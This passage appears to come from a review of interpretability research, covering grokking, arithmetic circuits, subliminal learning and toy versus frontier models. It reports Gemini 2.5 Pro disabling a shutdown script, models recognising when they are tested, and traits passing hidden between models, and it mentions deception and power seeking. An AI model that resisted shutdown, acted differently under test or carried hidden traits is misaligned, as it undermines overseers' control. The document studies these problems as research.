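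### When and why grokking happens

Most explanations of the delay involve a competition between memorisation and a general algorithm. Varma and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), propose that the general algorithm is more efficient, meaning that it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Experiments confirmed their predictions that a network that has generalised can go back to memorising if it continues training on too little data, and that a network trained on an intermediate amount of data can stop at partial accuracy.

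Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this idea into a formula for the length of the delay:

delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · log(N₁/N₂)

Here η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), λ is the weight decay, and N₁ and N₂ are the sums of the squared weights after memorisation and after generalisation. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a roughly constant proportion per step, so the time it takes to bring the sum from N₁ down to N₂ depends on the logarithm of their ratio. Across 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay and learning rate much as the formula predicts. The team could predict the delay from measurements at the moment of memorisation, with an average error of about 35%. This is progress towards the forecast that Nanda and colleagues could not make.

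The formula fits other results less well. It implies that, within limits, more weight decay always shortens the delay. In Manir and Rupa's transformers, the average delay was about 35,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.5, 65,000 at 2 and 24,000 at 5. They used only three seeds per setting and the delays varied widely, so this could be noise. The limits can also be narrow. Their simpler networks generalised fastest at a weight decay of 0.001, but couldn't memorise the training data at 0.002 and didn't generalise within 400,000 steps at 0.00001.

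In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified two-layer network that frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that wins is the one that happens to start out strong and well aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. This would explain why networks with different seeds end up with different frequencies.

In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) tested whether the ordinary layers memorise first and attention later takes over. In all 12 pairs of networks, attention was already contributing more than the ordinary layers to the correct training answers before generalisation began. Yang concludes that the network recodes its existing circuit into frequencies rather than moving the computation from one part to another.

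Grokking can occur without modular arithmetic, or even a neural network. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic, by controlling the size of the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which has no layers and cannot form circuits. Delayed generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a network has discovered an algorithm.

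### Arithmetic in large language models

The last digit of an ordinary sum follows addition modulo 10, so a language model could use something like the Clock for the digits if it also kept track of the rough size of the answer. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence of this in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

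In all three models, the representation of a number was close to a helix, made of a straight line for size and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced its internal representation of the first number with a helix fitted to a different number, and measured how far the output moved towards the new answer. The helix had 86% of the effect of the model's real activations, compared with 73% for the same number of directions from principal component analysis.

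They then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention moves the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the text, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and later layers convert it into a word. At some layers, the nine-number helix for the answer described the model's state better than 27 principal components did.

This is impressive evidence that the representation carries over. The evidence for the algorithm is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step where the model combines two helices into one, and that step distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza. They note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate it in the tiny network either. The answer helix also mattered less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. The models they chose read each of these numbers as a single token, whereas models that read one digit at a time must need extra steps.

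Levy and Geva (2024) argue that language models represent numbers by their digits in base 10. This is largely compatible with the helix, since a circle with period 10 encodes the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic, only a collection of rules of thumb carried out by particular neurons. That is harder to reconcile with a Clock, although a neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 could be either a rule of thumb or part of a circle.

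*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, handles size and last digit separately when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. Another recognises a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and produces an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95. The second path is addition modulo 10, but the paper describes it as a lookup table and not as a rotation, so the trigonometric method has not been found in a commercial model.

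### Grokking in pretraining

It is unclear whether language models grok during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. The strongest reason for doubt is that the tiny experiments are set up to produce a delay between memorising and generalising. They repeat a small set of examples thousands of times, but a language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so it has much less chance to memorise it first. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, training and test loss fell together. Their networks also did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). Their experiments used a weight decay of 1, while 0.1 is common for language models.

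The part of this objection about weight decay is weaker than the part about training set size. The original million-step run had no weight decay, so strong weight decay is not always necessary. But Power and colleagues saw the long delays mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise, and ordinary pretraining is very different from that.

In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined checkpoints saved while OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, made a single pass through its training data. They report that grokking occurs at different times for different groups of data, so the overall loss shows no sudden jump. If so, a smooth training curve could hide many small delays in generalisation. It is less clear whether these delays have the same cause as the delay in modular addition. In modular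 addition, researchers could delete the frequencies used by a known algorithm and track how it replaced memorisation, but nobody has a comparable description of what OLMoE learns for a typical group of texts.

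## Whether findings from tiny networks hold for frontier models

The OLMoE result is hard to interpret because two networks can behave alike for different reasons. To show that a large network uses the same mechanism as a tiny one, researchers have to find the mechanism's parts in the large network, change them, and check that the output changes in a way that this mechanism would produce and competing ones wouldn't. Kantamneni and Tegmark did most of this for the number helix, but not for the step that would distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

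A general principle can hold in both tiny and frontier networks even if their circuits differ. To show that large models also let rare features overlap, for example, researchers need numerical predictions that hold across many such models, and ideally experiments that vary the supposed cause. For the link between width and loss, they have measurements that match the predictions but no such experiments on language models.

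A more practical test of a research method is whether it outperforms simpler methods at useful tasks on large models. Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record on this test.

### The compressed-computation model

A finding cannot carry over to frontier models if it was wrong about the tiny network. Superposition usually refers to storage, but a layer might also compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a tiny network that seemed to do this by computing the ReLU of each of its 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Most of the inputs were zero at any one time.

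The trained network had a lower loss than it would have had if it had used its 50 neurons to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignored the rest. It apparently did this by spreading all 100 functions across its neurons. The simpler approach would give a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, because an active input is a random number between −1 and 1, so ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, and half of the functions are ignored.

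Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a quirk of the design. Besides going through the neurons, the inputs also travelled straight to the output, along 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Interference between these directions let a little of every input leak into the outputs for the others. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting this leakage, although nobody had meant that to be part of the task. In effect, they were learning

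y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a 100-by-100 table of small numbers that mixes the inputs together.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero and retrained the network, it no longer beat the baseline loss of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. Filling M with random numbers restored the advantage, and larger numbers increased it up to a point. When they removed the mixing from a trained network and continued training, the loss returned to the baseline, which suggests that the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. The "probably" in their title is fair, because weights they built from M alone beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network. The baseline is also not quite the right comparison, because it assumes labels with no mixing.

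The network's small size made the error much easier to isolate. Bhagat and colleagues could rewrite the model as an equivalent single-layer model in which the unintended term appeared separately, then delete that term and retrain. Nobody could isolate such a term so cleanly in a large language model. Still, the original researchers, including Stefan Heimersheim, who also worked on the correction, missed part of a task they had designed themselves. Ground truth therefore depends on how well researchers understand their own set-up. Whether large networks compute in superposition remains an open question.

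### Google DeepMind's objection and the replies

Google DeepMind's interpretability team worries that findings from tiny networks may not generalise even when the networks do what their builders intended. In December 2025 it advised researchers to begin open-ended exploration in settings that resemble future AI systems in important ways, such as models that reason at length or real cases of deception by deployed models. It left out toy models, small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models deliberately trained to misbehave, arguing that these are so artificial that researchers can easily end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise".

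The team still thinks great projects of this kind are possible, but it holds them to a higher standard, requiring a convincing safety goal and a proxy task for it. This is partly because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. It concedes that people who expect advanced AI to look very different from today's models might reasonably prefer topics, such as superposition, that have stayed relevant for years and across model designs.

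One commenter on the post objected that nobody can plan important discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another argued that artificial problems may be better stand-ins for future systems than real problems with current ones. For example, researchers can often get a current model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer. This may stop working once models are capable enough to recognize the technique, and researchers could test this by building a model that already recognizes it.

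In reply, one of the post's authors accepted using artificial models to test a specific, narrow prediction, but doubted that exploring one freely would lead to useful discoveries. The same distinction seems right for tiny networks. Studying modular addition is unlikely to teach researchers much about deception. It is much more useful to test a proposed tool on planted features, because a tool that fails there is unlikely to work on a frontier model.

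*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal reply by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older aim of understanding networks completely. It compares such understanding to using a debugger instead of scattering print statements through a program. If a model might be scheming, its behaviour may fit several explanations, and only examining its internal workings would tell them apart. Researchers who know why a safety method works would also be better able to predict when it will fail.

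In this plan, small models are intermediate steps. A circuit published in 2022 for a simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. According to the reply, its author's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models specially trained to have few connections. The author does not expect the method to scale to frontier models, but hopes researchers could learn from a fully understood GPT-1 how to build a fully understood GPT-2. A commenter wanted to start even smaller, with one-layer models, and move to two and then four layers only after fully understanding the smaller models.

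Another commenter doubted that the goal is attainable. Large models absorb more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Also, when a researcher deletes one component, others compensate for it, so the experiment gives a misleading answer.

### AlgZoo and mechanistic estimates

*AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offers a way to measure how far off full understanding of large models is. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and large language models can easily do the same tasks. ARC therefore argues that researchers will probably need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand a large model.

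ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether it lets someone deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. A very crude estimate would be that a network choosing among ten options is right 10% of the time. A good one is at least as close to the true accuracy as an estimate from random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. For full understanding, ARC uses a stricter test that also counts how many coincidences in the weights the explanation has to assume.

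The smallest network that ARC works through has 10 parameters. It takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and outputs the position of the second largest, that is, the smaller one. In an ideal version, one hidden neuron would end up at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and the other at ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and whichever was positive would give the answer.

The trained network comes very close to this. Its weights divide the possible pairs of inputs into six regions, and ARC could prove that the network is always right in four of them. In the other two, the weight it gives x₀ differs from the weight it gives x₁ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes when x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. This implies an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the error rate as well.

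The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would no longer be an adequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the work. Its estimate roughly matched sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network.

The approach fails on a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found approximate descriptions for five of its 16 hidden neurons. Some track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one of the recent ones left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations add up. ARC could use the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but that network needs 22 neurons. Most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in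 it, so the hand-built network did not show ARC how the trained one does the task.

ARC challenged other researchers to produce a mechanistic estimate for this network that matches sampling, which it would consider a major breakthrough. Nobody seems to have published one as of December 2026. When ARC announced a related contest in 2026, it called good estimates for trained networks "challenging, even for tiny models". The contest uses random, untrained networks instead, and ARC hopes to adapt the winning methods to each step of training later. ARC encourages entrants to use language models, which it says are rapidly improving at such problems, so the 432-parameter challenge may be solved soon.

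Untrained networks have already proved easier to analyze. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimated the average output of random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. The estimates beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Depth is part of the problem, because ARC's methods get worse as layers are added, and the 432-parameter network applies its layer ten times. Researchers can also explain the modular-addition network, which has 226,000 weights, far better than ARC's 432-parameter network, although by a looser standard.

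So the difficulty of understanding a network may not rise steadily from hundreds of parameters to billions, and some parts of a large model may be easier to understand than the AlgZoo networks. But a large model that can do everything those networks do presumably contains some parts that are at least as hard. ARC's argument is a strong warning to people who want complete explanations. It has less force against Google DeepMind, which says that a highly incomplete understanding was enough to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. ARC, by contrast, wants to know whether there are unusual situations in which an AI system would undermine human control, and a clever system might recognise researchers' tests for this.

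### Subliminal learning

Tiny networks can also help explain an effect that researchers first noticed in large ones. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment, in which Cloud's team told a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained another copy of the same model on the numbers, and the copy came to prefer owls too.

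*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in two small open models. Developers often train one model on the output of another, so a harmful trait could spread through data that looks safe.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that says when to expect this. It requires the student to start from the same weights as the teacher, or very close to them. Suppose that both start from the same weights and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that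 change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was about. If Δ came from learning a trait, the student tends to learn some of the trait as well. Without the shared start, J differs between the two networks and the argument fails. This fits the language-model results, where the effect occurs mainly between copies of the same model.

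The theorem covers only a single small step, but real training takes thousands. Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has about 270,000 parameters and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise.

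The student saw no digits or labels during this training, but it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each training step that also improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the meaningless outputs as well as before. In the normal runs, the training steps overlapped only slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition. The similarity averaged less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is identical, but it was positive on about 78% of steps, which was enough for the student to learn to classify digits.

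The principle that a shared start lets traits pass through unrelated data thus holds in both the classifier and the language models, but the detailed mechanism may differ. Blank and colleagues found that in two open language models, the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a single direction to the activations, and the student learns a similar direction. They saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The digit classifier learned without an add-on, and its training involved no such instruction. A researcher who studied only the classifier could have understood why copies of a model are vulnerable, but not predicted which traits pass between them. Blank and colleagues could predict this fairly well by checking how strongly the teacher's direction changed the original model's preferences.

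A proposed fix also gave different results in the two settings. Liminal training initially penalises the student for moving away from the original model, then gradually removes the penalty. Its inventors reported that it suppressed subliminal learning in small language models. In the digit classifier, it lowered average accuracy only from 55% to 49%. Kitkana and Arora found that it mostly delayed the learning, which sped up again as the penalty faded. They suggest this delay may be why the method can look effective. Training the language models for longer after the penalty ends would be a good test of this.

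### Safety questions that need a capable model

Subliminal learning suits a small network because the theorem involves only weights, outputs and a shared starting point. Many other safety questions depend on what a model knows about the world. A tiny network could learn to behave differently whenever an input labelled "test" is switched on, but the researcher would have supplied the distinction. Developers need to know whether a model can work out from realistic clues that it is being tested, and what it does then. There was little to study until models were capable enough to show this behaviour. Google DeepMind notes that people had discussed it for years but that, apart from minor cases, nobody observed it before 2025.

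Even a seemingly simple question about shutdown can require a model that understands instructions. In another Google DeepMind investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished solving maths problems. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, although the behaviour looked like a drive for self-preservation. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. A network that only adds numbers could not show this confusion, because it does not follow instructions.

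Small language models are a compromise between tiny networks and frontier models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The experiments used open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. These models are millions of times larger than ARC's 432-parameter network, but the agents could still test an idea in about 30 minutes on a single chip.

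For each problem, the team tested one of the leading fixes on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team had used that benchmark to choose among the leading fixes, so separate conversational audits are better evidence. In those audits, the improvements mostly held on the larger models too. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the fixes did not generalise.

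The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), also describes an experiment close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data that raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Other agents reduced the same ten problems in open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In all these cases the agents started a new search on the large model, which is good evidence that the search procedure carries over, but nobody has shown that a fix found on a model with 2 billion parameters would work on a frontier model. The team did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. They also warn that some failures may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, which would make them far slower to study than failures that appear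 within half an hour.
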